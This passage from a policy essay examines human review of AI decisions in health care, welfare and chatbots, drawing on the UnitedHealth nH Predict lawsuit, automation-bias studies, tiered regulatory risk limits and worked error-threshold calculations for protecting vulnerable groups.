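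California's Department of Managed Health Care can fine health plans for each violation and must check compliance during its periodic surveys. Its $15 million fine against Anthem Blue Cross in January 2026 was for a different violation, mishandling members' complaints, according to its *DMHC fines Anthem Blue Cross $15 million* (2026).

Illinois went further for psychotherapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations, make therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves the plan, but the act does not define what that review involves. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar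 law in 2025, with fines of up to $15,000.

Many other states have considered rules on AI in health care. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* asks whether physicians under such rules would supervise the AI's output or only give it legitimacy. A lawsuit in Minnesota may partly depend on the answer.

### The dispute over nominal review

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and others sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing him with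 about six million earlier patients.

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but let the contract claims proceed. The insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the main question is whether they did. UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make those decisions, and the court has not yet ruled on that.

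Potter reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the company applied the target strictly, even fully qualified clinicians could have had little freedom to disagree with the software.

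The court has allowed the plaintiffs to look for evidence of this. A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on its internal AI review board and on how it trained, paid and evaluated the staff who recommend care, but not the source code. The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is suspicious, but it would not by itself prove that software made the decisions.

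The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information on whether the other 99,800 denials were correct. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower.

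The lawsuit against UnitedHealth is moving too slowly to be a good substitute for a prompt and proper review. In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked to replace another named plaintiff, William Hull, with the executors of his estate (*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) puts the trial-ready date at about December 2027.

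Cigna, another insurer, faces a suit alleging that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, a stricter licence requirement would have made no difference, because the reviewers were already doctors. They lacked either the time to review each claim carefully or a reason to do so.

### Whether expertise protects against wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms. Long experience gave some protection, but accuracy among moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81% to 25%, almost as much as among beginners. The study was small, and the researchers first built up the radiologists' trust in the suggestions, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary practice.

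Later research suggests experience is an even less reliable guide. Feiyang Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI. Neither years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging, nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit from using AI.

Training in AI does not solve the problem either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. One group received correct advice from a language model, and its diagnostic accuracy was 85%. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and its accuracy was 73%. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

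Expertise can also fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Working without the AI, these experienced doctors found growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but a hospital should probably not treat a ten-year-old licence as proof that a reviewer can still work unaided.

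Whether a reviewer helps depends partly on how good the AI is. Medical Economics cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved results when the people alone were better than the AI, but worsened results when the AI alone was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

The residual-error formula helps to explain this. A reviewer reduces the number of wrong outputs only if she corrects more errors, *e* × *d*, than she spoils correct outputs, (1 − *e*) × *f*. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and she corrects half of its errors, she does more good than harm if she spoils fewer than about 5.6% of the correct outputs. At a 1% error rate, the limit drops to about 0.5%. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled output, the limit rises again to about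 5%. A reviewer who does more harm than good on an adult ward could therefore be well worth having on a neonatal ward if missed errors do more harm there.

How people and machines work together also matters. Berz cites research covering more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases, in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, but groups that combined people and AI were more accurate still, because people and AI made different mistakes. This is a reason to collect the doctor's opinion separately and compare it with the AI's, rather than ask her to approve the AI's. But the research used written cases, and a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient looks much sicker than the chart suggests. BMJ Digital Health & AI (2026), in *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, notes the same limit in tests where AI alone beat doctors who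 were using the same AI.

### How much to leave to the clinician

Regulators still mostly rely on clinicians. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that this leaves too much to the individual provider. Regulators test a product centrally and well-funded hospitals can test it again locally, but neither catches everything, and small hospitals often lack the staff to test at all. The remaining problems are left to a doctor who may have neither the training nor the time to find them.

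Price also points out that requiring an expert reviewer can defeat the purpose of using AI to bring specialist care to places without specialists. He told Michigan Law that a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's job loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer. For now, he wants hospitals to give clinicians a clear and limited task, since explaining a result kindly to a patient is different from verifying it. In the longer term, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants developers to test AI for use with little expert oversight, and experts to audit random samples once it is on the market.

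Random samples protect small groups poorly. If newborns are 5% of a hospital's patients, an audit of 1,000 random orders would include about 50 of theirs. If 4% of newborns' doses were wrong, the auditors would see about two errors, too few to tell whether the tool was unreliable or the errors were due to chance. Price's plan would protect newborns much better if the auditors drew a large sample from the neonatal ward.

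Berz considers the opposite worry, that a doctor who overrules a better-performing machine could be negligent. Under English law, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did and that opinion is logically defensible. Berz argues that the machine's better average performance does not by itself oblige her to follow it. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform her, and its average can hide worse results for patients with rare conditions or from minorities missing from the training data.

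In Berz's view, a doctor can have a duty to follow an AI tool's recommendation only if using the tool is lawful, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and she can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. She would then need a reason beyond unease to depart from it, such as evidence that the tool performs badly on patients like hers. A doctor could also be negligent for relying on a tool that nobody had validated for her patient's group. This protects vulnerable patients from doctors who wrongly ignore a tool or wrongly rely on one. For example, a doctor treating a newborn could safely ignore a tool tested only on adults, and might be in breach of her duty if she followed it.

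The requirement that the doctor understand the tool's reasoning seems less convincing. Explanations can make wrong answers more persuasive, as citations did for the doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues. Doctors also prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show they work. A doctor would likewise have good reason to trust a tool that had proved very accurate in a large trial on newborns, even if it didn't explain each dose. It would be better to make any duty to follow the tool depend on separate test results for the patient's group than on an explanation of its reasoning.

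### Automated reviewers and people who know the group

Software can also do some of the reviewing. It does not tire or need a licence, and it can check every order at any hour. But it is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose a dosing tool gets 4% of newborns' doses wrong. A checker that misses a fifth of those errors leaves 0.8% of doses wrong, while one that shares most of the tool's weaknesses and misses four-fifths leaves 3.2%. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found in one large dataset that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A simple fixed limit on the dose per kilogram may therefore be a better check on a language model than a second language model.

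An automated reviewer also fits within SB 1120 if it works in the patient's favour. The law stops software from refusing care, but an insurer could use an automated reviewer to find refusals that look mistaken and send them to a second doctor.

Former welfare claimants and parents of sick children have experience of the affected group that professionals often lack. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) argues that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The argument is plausible but is not an experimental finding. In Michigan, a former claimant could probably have told the unemployment agency that people stop checking their online accounts once they find work.

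It would be unfair to expect relatives to catch clinical errors. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* criticises a proposal for telling patients about AI, which uses the example of a daughter checking an AI-written nursing note about her mother. She would need to know what the note should contain and what counts as a mistake. People with experience of the affected group are more useful where they can change the design of a system. American research rules similarly require the board that reviews studies in prisons to include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative.

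### When a stricter licence adds safety

A stricter licence requirement makes people safer if specialists catch errors that other reviewers miss and there are enough specialists to do the work. Suppose any hospital pharmacist catches 50% of the errors in newborns' doses and a paediatric pharmacist catches 80%, but the paediatric pharmacists have time for only 40% of the orders. If only paediatric pharmacists may review orders and the rest go out unchecked, they catch 32% of all errors. This rule catches more errors than letting any pharmacist review only if the specialists can cover more than 62.5% of the orders.

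The hospital can do better by using both specialists and other pharmacists. In an invented example, the riskiest 40% of orders contain 80% of the errors. If specialists check those orders and other pharmacists check the rest, together they catch 74% of all errors. This result depends on the hospital's ability to tell which orders are risky. A paediatric pharmacist at another hospital could also review urgent weekend orders remotely.

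Reviewers at insurance companies need time and independence more urgently than specialist expertise. A rule that only a specialist may refuse treatment would help when a patient has an unusual disease, but a specialist who has one second per case, or a target for agreeing with the software, would review cases little better than a clerk. Regulators could do more by requiring insurers to record how long each review took and by banning targets tied to the software's predictions.

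The Illinois law is harder to judge. A licensed therapist can notice that a client is in danger and is answerable to a licensing board, so the law protects people who would see a therapist if they couldn't use AI therapy. But about a third of Americans live in areas that the federal government classifies as short of mental-health professionals, and the law does not increase the supply. For a person on a six-month waiting list, the alternative to AI therapy may be no therapy, or a general-purpose chatbot that never claims to be a therapist. The state could keep the licence requirement for diagnosis and treatment plans, and allow supervised trials of AI tools for people still waiting.

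## Setting acceptable error rates

Even a qualified reviewer with enough time will miss some errors. An institution that uses AI therefore has to decide how many errors it will accept, and whether it will accept fewer for vulnerable people. AI laws mostly don't set these limits. Regulators of pesticides, factories and radiation have set such limits for decades, and several are stricter for some people than for others.

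### Limits that depend on who bears the risk

When the US Environmental Protection Agency limits pesticide residues on food, it must normally apply "an additional tenfold margin of safety" for infants and children. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 introduced this rule, which is now in Title 21 of the U.S. Code. Suppose animals show no ill effects from a daily dose of 10 mg of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight. Regulators customarily divide that dose by ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives 0.1 mg per kilogram. The extra margin for children reduces it to 0.01 mg per kilogram.

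Congress required the margin because a chemical may be toxic to a child before or after birth, and because the data on children may be incomplete. The EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it is safe for children, so a manufacturer that wants a looser limit has to produce the data.

A similar rule for AI would set a limit ten times stricter for children until the developer had tested its tool on them. This limit would be harder to apply than one on pesticide, because a farmer can leave less pesticide on an apple without knowing exactly how toxic it is, but a hospital cannot tell whether it has cut an error rate it has never measured. Until it has test results, the hospital would have to restrict the tool instead, for example by having a pharmacist calculate every newborn's dose independently.

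The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets the upper limit on the annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the benefit of society. The tenfold gap, which frailty can't explain, seems to rest on consent and benefit, since a worker has taken the job and is paid for it. For both groups, HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between that level and the upper limits, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE still relies on this framework, although the upper limits are only guidelines and rarely matter in practice. In 1999–2000, for example, the risk for British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, well below the limit for workers.

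Vulnerability has a more direct effect on the advice that HSE gives councils about building near chemical plants. HSE maps the yearly chance that a typical resident would receive a "dangerous dose", which would severely distress everyone exposed and kill about 1% of them. It generally advises against houses where that chance is above 10 in a million, primary schools and old people's homes where it is above 1 in a million, and large hospitals where it is above 0.3 in a million. It does not object to small workplaces even in the zone nearest the plant, because it expects the people there to be fit and easy to organise in an emergency. HSE uses the same map for everyone and sets stricter limits for buildings whose occupants are more vulnerable, rather than calculating a separate risk for frail residents. An agency that knew little about individual claimants could copy this method.

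American radiation rules distinguish between more groups. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Dose Limits* allow an adult worker up to 50 millisieverts (mSv) a year and a worker under 18 up to 5 mSv. An embryo may receive up to 5 mSv over the pregnancy, but this limit applies only if the woman has declared her pregnancy to her employer. The Code's *Dose limits for individual members of the public* allows a site to expose each person to up to 1 mSv a year. The limit is the same for babies and adults, so the site does not have to find out who lives nearby.

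| Rule | Looser limit | Stricter limit | Ratio | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide on food (US) | Usual safety margin | Extra margin for infants and children | 10 | Sensitivity and missing data |
| Risk of death from work (Britain) | Workers: 1 in 1,000 a year | Public: 1 in 10,000 a year | 10 | Consent and benefit |
| Building near chemical plants (Britain) | Houses: 10 in a million a year | Primary schools, old people's homes: 1 in a million a year | 10 | Sensitivity and difficulty of escape |
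| Radiation at work (US) | Adults: 50 mSv a year | Under-18s: 5 mSv a year | 10 | Sensitivity and consent |
| Radiation, workers and public (US) | Adult workers: 50 mSv a year | Public: 1 mSv a year | 50 | Consent and benefit, and the presence of children |

The number ten appears so often that it is probably chosen more for convenience than on the basis of measurements. That does not justify dismissing it, because a regulator that knows children need more protection, but not how much more, has to choose some number.

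Most of these limits also apply to a person's total risk over a year, not to each decision. If a hospital gets 0.2% of newborns' doses wrong and a sick baby receives 200 doses, the baby has about a 33% chance of at least one wrong dose. An error rate that sounds strict may therefore be too high for people who are subject to many of the system's decisions, as sick or poor people often are.

A limit alone also gives an institution no reason to do better than the limit. American nuclear plants and hospitals have therefore had a second duty, to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to abolish this duty but keep the limits, with more rigorous precautions as doses approach them. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC's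 chairman said this would only remove ambiguity. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses. Both may be right. Similarly, a welfare agency with a clear 2% error limit and no further duty would know exactly what it had to do, but it could stop improving once its error rate fell to 1.9%.

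### When to stop a payment

An AI system that looks for benefits fraud can stop an honest claimant's payment (a false positive) or miss a fraud (a false negative). Let C_FP and C_FN be the costs of these errors, and *p* the probability that a particular claim is fraudulent. If the agency stops the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it lets the payment continue, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Stopping the payment is the cheaper choice when

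(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which is the same as saying that *p* is greater than the threshold

*t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose missing a fraud does 1 unit of harm, and wrongly stopping payment to a comfortable claimant, who can live on savings until the agency corrects the mistake, also does 1. Stopping the payment then does less expected harm than continuing it only if the probability of fraud is above 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. For a destitute claimant, who may lose her home, wrongly stopping the payment does 10 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91.

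Suppose 100 claims each have a 60% chance of being fraudulent. If the claimants are comfortable, stopping all the payments wrongs 40 people and does 40 units of harm, while continuing them does 60 units through missed fraud, so the agency should stop the payments. If the claimants are destitute, stopping the payments does 400 units of harm and continuing them still does 60, so the agency should continue them.

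The value of 10 is a judgment, but the threshold is not very sensitive to it. A value of 5 gives a threshold of 0.83 and a value of 20 gives 0.95, and all three thresholds are far above 0.5. A more serious problem is that *p* may not mean the same thing for both groups. If the software assumes steady earnings, as Robodebt did, claims that it scores at 0.95 might be fraudulent 95% of the time among people with regular wages but only 60% of the time among people with casual work. The higher threshold would then protect destitute claimants much less than it appears to.

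Another objection is that a higher threshold lets destitute people get away with more fraud, and gives others a reason to pretend to be destitute. The agency can reduce both problems by investigating before it decides. Suppose an investigation costs 0.2 units, always finds the truth, and leaves the payment running in the meantime. It is worth doing when 0.2 is less than both the expected loss from stopping the payment and the expected loss from continuing it. This is true when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8 for comfortable claimants, and between 0.2 and 0.98 for destitute ones. The agency would stop a comfortable claimant's payment without an investigation if *p* was above 0.8, but would almost never do so to a destitute claimant. The main effect of claimants' vulnerability is that a person should look at many more of the cases against them.

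Vulnerability can also lower a threshold. When a dosing tool warns of a possible overdose, a false alarm delays the medicine, while a missed overdose may kill. If the harm to a vulnerable patient is rated 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed overdose, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of an overdose is above about 5%. If the same missed overdose is rated only 4 for a less vulnerable adult, that adult's threshold is 20%. Whether "stricter" means a higher or lower threshold depends on which error would harm the vulnerable person more.

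### Four rules for one agency

The threshold applies to a single decision. An agency also has to decide what error rate after review it will accept for each group.

Suppose its software proposes 10,000 suspensions a year, 9,000 of them for comfortable claimants and 1,000 for destitute ones. In both groups, 5% of the proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, which again leaves 2%. The agency can pay for closer review, with costs in the same units as before:

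| Review of each case | Errors caught | Errors left | Extra cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 2% | 0 |
| Thorough | 90% | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| Thorough, with a second official | 96% | 0.2% | 0.08 |
| The same, with a call to the claimant | 98% | 0.1% | 0.10 |

(All these figures are invented, and reviewers are assumed not to reject any correct suspensions.)

The agency could choose among four rules. The first sets one error rate for everyone, here 2%. The second equalises expected harm, which is the error rate multiplied by the harm an error causes. An error causes 1 unit of harm to a comfortable claimant and 10 to a destitute one, so error rates of 2% and 0.2% give both an expected harm of 0.02 units. The third minimises the total of expected harm and the cost of review, much as the Hand formula would. The fourth does the same but gives extra weight to losses suffered by people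 who are worse off, as prioritarians recommend. In this example, the 10 units already reflect what the loss means to a destitute claimant, and the rule multiplies them by a weight of 3.

Ordinary review is enough for the comfortable claimants under all four rules, leaving 180 wrong suspensions at a cost of 180. The rules differ in how they treat the other 1,000 claimants:

| Rule | Error rate for destitute claimants | Harm to them | Extra review cost | Total cost, both groups |
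|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error rate for all | 2% | 200 | 0 | 380 |
| Equal expected harm | 0.2% | 20 | 80 | 280 |
| Least total cost | 0.5% | 50 | 30 | 260 |
| Priority-weighted cost | 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 290 |

A single error rate for all claimants is simple and doesn't require the agency to find out who is destitute. But destitute claimants, who make up a tenth of the cases, then bear more than half of the harm. The agency could give everyone the 0.2% rate, but the extra review would cost 800, more than twice the harm that errors now cause.

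Equal expected harm is easy to defend to a claimant because everyone bears the same risk. But it allows what philosophers call levelling down. If the agency stopped reviewing comfortable claimants' cases, their error rate would rise to 5% and their expected harm to 0.05. An error rate of 0.5% for the destitute group would then satisfy the rule. The agency could comply this way while making some people worse off and protecting the others less.

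Minimising total cost avoids that, but it protects destitute claimants only while closer review costs little. If each level of closer review cost 0.2 units or more per case, the rule would leave their error rate at 2%, however unfair that seemed. HSE likewise criticises purely cost-based rules for putting no upper limit on the risk to any one person.

The result of the priority-weighted rule depends heavily on the weight. With a weight of 1.5 instead of 3, it would choose the same 0.5% as the least-cost rule. HSE acknowledges that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing, say, the death of a child with that of an old person. But it describes a cruder way to favour safety, which is to require a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

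HSE accounts for both fairness and cost by setting an upper limit on risk that protects every individual, and comparing costs and benefits below it. That seems the best model for the welfare agency too. It could cap the expected harm to any claimant, regardless of savings elsewhere, and then use the weighted or unweighted cost rule to decide how much further to reduce harm. The cap prevents the worst results of the cost rules, and because it is absolute, the agency cannot meet it by treating another group worse.

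### How to get from 2% to 0.2%

If the agency chose equal expected harm, it would have to cut errors affecting destitute claimants tenfold. With review alone, that would mean catching 96% of the software's mistakes. Two officials who each catch 80% would manage this if the second caught four-fifths of what the first let through. In practice the second would probably catch less, because the two are likely to miss some of the same mistakes. If each official caught only 44%, like the experts in *EduPanel*, it would take six, working independently, to reach 96%.

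Better software is often a more realistic way to reach the target. If only 0.5% of proposals were wrong, reviewers who caught 60% of errors would be good enough. The agency could also combine the two, with 1% of proposals wrong and reviewers catching 80%. It might get there by using actual weekly earnings instead of averages, or by letting the software propose a suspension only when the evidence is very strong. The second method misses more fraud. (A threshold of 0.91 would not be enough by itself, since a claim exactly at the threshold still has a 9% chance of being honest.)

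The agency can also reduce the harm that each error does. If it paid destitute claimants enough to cover rent and food while it investigated, a wrong suspension might do them 1 unit of harm instead of 10, and both groups would face equal expected harm at the existing 2% rate. This may be the cheapest solution, and it does not require anyone to get better at spotting mistakes. It works for benefits because the agency can keep paying, but a hospital has no equivalent way to limit the harm from an overdose that a baby has already received.

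### Errors that averages hide

So far both groups have had the same error rate. Suppose instead that the residual rate is 1.5% for comfortable claimants and 6.5% for destitute ones, perhaps because their earnings are less regular. The overall rate would still be 2%, but 65 destitute people would wrongly lose their payments instead of 20. The total harm from errors would be 785 units, about double the earlier figure.

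An update could lower the overall error rate and still increase the total harm. If it cut the comfortable group's rate to 1% and raised the destitute group's to 9%, the overall rate would fall to 1.8% while the harm rose to 990. The agency therefore needs to measure the error rate within each group separately.

HSE gives an example from gas safety. In the late 1990s, the public's average yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. But some landlords were skipping simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average risk.

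Measuring a low error rate in a small group is difficult. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, a tester needs enough error-free cases to bring this chance down to 5%, which is about 3/*r* cases (the "rule of three"). For a limit of 0.2%, that is about 1,500 cases. The agency has only 1,000 proposed suspensions of destitute claimants a year, so it would need to go 18 months without an error to show that it meets the limit.

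One error in the sample raises the number of cases needed to about 2,400. Good systems will also often fail the test. A system with a true error rate of 0.1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 cases without an error. Someone also has to establish the right answer in each case, which can take much longer than the original review.

The problem gets worse as the groups get narrower. If 50 of the destitute claimants also have a serious mental illness, and the system makes no errors on those 50, this shows only that its error rate for such claimants is probably below 6%. That is too weak to support a claim that the system is safe for them, and reporting it as "no errors found" would be misleading.

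When one site has too few cases to verify a low error rate, agencies and hospitals can pool results. Thirty neonatal wards with 50 orders each can together provide the 1,500 needed, as long as they use the tool in similar ways. Agencies and hospitals can also test the software and the reviewers separately, which takes far fewer cases. If 20 of 400 proposals are wrong before review, the software's error rate is about 5%. If reviewers then catch all of 75 planted errors, they probably miss fewer than 4% of errors, by the rule of three. Multiplying the two rates gives a residual error rate of about 0.2%. This is a rough estimate, because both figures are uncertain and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

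Where even that is impossible, the pesticide rule suggests that the developer or deployer should have to show that the system is safe for the group, and that a lack of data should count as a reason for extra protection. A regulator could accept a fixed limit on doses or a ban on automatic suspensions instead of proof that the error rate is below 0.2%.

### When either error hurts the same person

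In the fraud example, a false positive hurts the claimant and a false negative costs the public money. In child protection, either error can hurt the child, because officials who wrongly suspect a family may frighten her or take her from parents who were looking after her well.

Suppose that for an older child with other adults to turn to, missed abuse does 10 units of harm and a wrongful intervention does 5. The software should then flag a case when the probability of abuse exceeds 5/(5 + 10), or one-third. For a very young child, both errors might be ten times as harmful, at 100 and 50 units. The threshold would still be one-third, so her vulnerability is no reason to flag her case more or less readily. But at the threshold, the expected harm of either choice is about 33 units for her and 3.3 for the older child, so it is worth spending up to ten times as much to find out the truth in her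 case. The agency should send her case to a more experienced official with more time. It should not simply tell the software to be more cautious, because flagging her case and not flagging it both risk serious harm.

The agency can also use different thresholds for different actions. If an unnecessary home visit does 1 unit of harm and missing abuse does 20, a visit is justified when the chance of abuse is above about 5%. If wrongly removing a child is as harmful as wrongly leaving her at home, removal is justified only when that chance is above 50%, and the threshold should be higher if wrongful removal is more harmful. A low threshold for visits also does harm, because most families near it will have done nothing wrong. If officials repeatedly visit a family because of the same misleading records, the family suffers more than 1 unit of harm.

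### Compared with a person, or with nothing

An error limit can do harm if it rules out a tool that is safer than the alternative. Suppose pharmacists get 1% of newborns' doses wrong working alone, and 0.5% wrong with an AI tool. A hospital that allows at most 0.2% would have to reject the tool, and about 100 of every 10,000 doses would be wrong instead of 50. The limit would make sense only if it also applied to the pharmacists and led the hospital to improve both. Human error rates can be high, as Kaushal and colleagues found with children's medication orders, though many such errors are harmless.

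A ban does much less harm when the group has a good alternative. British rules that HSE described in 2001 barred people under 18 from certain jobs in lead smelting and battery making. A 17-year-old could find other work, but a newborn who needs medicine must still get the dose from someone.

A fair comparison between the tool and people has to use the human error rate for the same group of patients, since pharmacists who are excellent with adults may be poor with babies. The size of the errors matters as well as their number. If people who make errors are usually off by 10% and the tool is occasionally off by a factor of ten, the tool could have the lower error rate and still do more damage.

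Software also tends to repeat its mistakes. Pharmacists make different mistakes on different days, but a fault in a dosing tool can affect every baby of a certain weight until someone notices. HSE has a separate limit for industrial accidents that could kill many people at once. It considers the risk intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. By the same reasoning, a tool that only matches the human error rate may not be good enough, particularly if the hospital has no quick way to detect a fault and switch the tool off.

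For some people, the alternative to an AI system is no service at all. Suppose 1,000 people live in a region without a specialist, and 100 of them have a treatable illness that does each of them 10 units of harm if nobody finds it. With no service, the total harm is 1,000 units. A screening tool that finds 80 of the 100, and wrongly alarms 45 healthy people, doing each of them 1 unit of harm, reduces the total to 245. The tool's 65 errors in 1,000 cases would be a poor record compared with a good clinic's, but using it does less harm than leaving these people with no service.

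The argument that a tool is better than nothing is a strong one for accepting a higher error rate, but it is easy to abuse. Some of the 20 people whose illness the tool misses might otherwise have travelled to a doctor, and may now stay at home because of a false result. A government that has a cheap tool available may also feel less pressure to pay for a clinic. If being better than nothing were always enough to justify a tool's error rate, the people with the worst services would permanently get the worst error rates.

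American pesticide law has a useful safeguard against this. For certain risks with no known safe level, the U.S. Code lets the EPA keep a pesticide limit that allows up to ten times the usual yearly risk, if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk or if losing it would seriously disrupt the food supply. The EPA must check after five years whether that reason still holds, and the limit must still meet the standard for children. A regulator could similarly let a screening tool operate at a higher error rate for a fixed period, then require evidence that patients still had nothing better.

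The fraud software could not qualify for this kind of exception. Without the software, an honest claimant would be paid, so the agency cannot justify a higher error rate by arguing that the software is better than no service.

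## Chatbots that reach vulnerable people with no professional in between

A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT answers anyone who types a question. Nobody reviews the answer before it arrives, and the software may have no information about the person beyond the question. Suppose someone asks how to pay off a credit card faster. A debt adviser would first ask about their income, but the chatbot suggests putting all spare money towards the debt. That suits a person with a secure job and some savings. A woman who lives on unemployment benefits and has no savings could follow the same advice and then miss her rent if a benefit payment came late.

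A chatbot provider often has no record of which users are vulnerable, so it must first decide whether to find out. A hospital, by contrast, can look up a patient's weight before it decides how closely to check a dose. The provider also cannot afford to have people check more than a tiny share of answers, so most of the protection has to come from the software.

### The same answer, judged for different people

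*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. The researchers collected Reddit posts asking for advice and had a language model turn them into general questions about health and personal finance. Two researchers then chose 48 questions, six for each of four themes per field, such as managing debt and buying a home. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered them.

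People with postgraduate degrees who reported working in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients who might ask such questions. For each theme, the researchers kept three profiles of low vulnerability, three of medium and three of high. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as a low income, heavy debts, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

Another AI model, o3, judged every answer twice. It considered how likely the answer was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards, and gave a score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The first time, it judged the answer for a generic user. The second time, it saw a client's profile and judged the same answer for that client. The approximate scores were:

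| Client's vulnerability | Judge did not see the profile | Judge saw the profile, health | Judge saw the profile, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The drop for highly vulnerable clients appeared with all three models and in both fields. A provider that tested only for a generic user would miss the drop, and so would one that averaged scores across real users. If the score were 5.5 for four in five users and 3 for the rest, the average would still be 5.

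The experiment's main weakness is that nobody compared the AI judge's scores with those of doctors or financial advisers. A model that reads that a client is poor, ill and alone may mark an answer down because the profile sounds alarming, even if the answer would do her no harm. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the drop in scores depends on their judge and its instructions, but they take the consistent pattern as a sign that the drop itself is real. The pattern is only weak evidence, because one biased judge would produce it for every model it scored. A drop is still plausible, since a general answer tends to leave out whatever matters only to a few people. Three invented profiles per level are also far too few to represent real users.

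### What users say about themselves

Real users often mention their circumstances, which might let the chatbot adapt its answer. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question, such as a yearly income or the size of a debt. They chose the facts using two separate rankings of 14 kinds of fact. Ten professionals per theme ranked them by importance for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they were to mention each one.

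Disclosure raised the score for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, but this was still about a point below the score the judge gave without seeing the profile. Medium-vulnerability clients gained very little. Using the users' ranking or the professionals' ranking made no significant difference, because the two groups mostly chose the same facts. Their top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts in health and 3.75 in finance.

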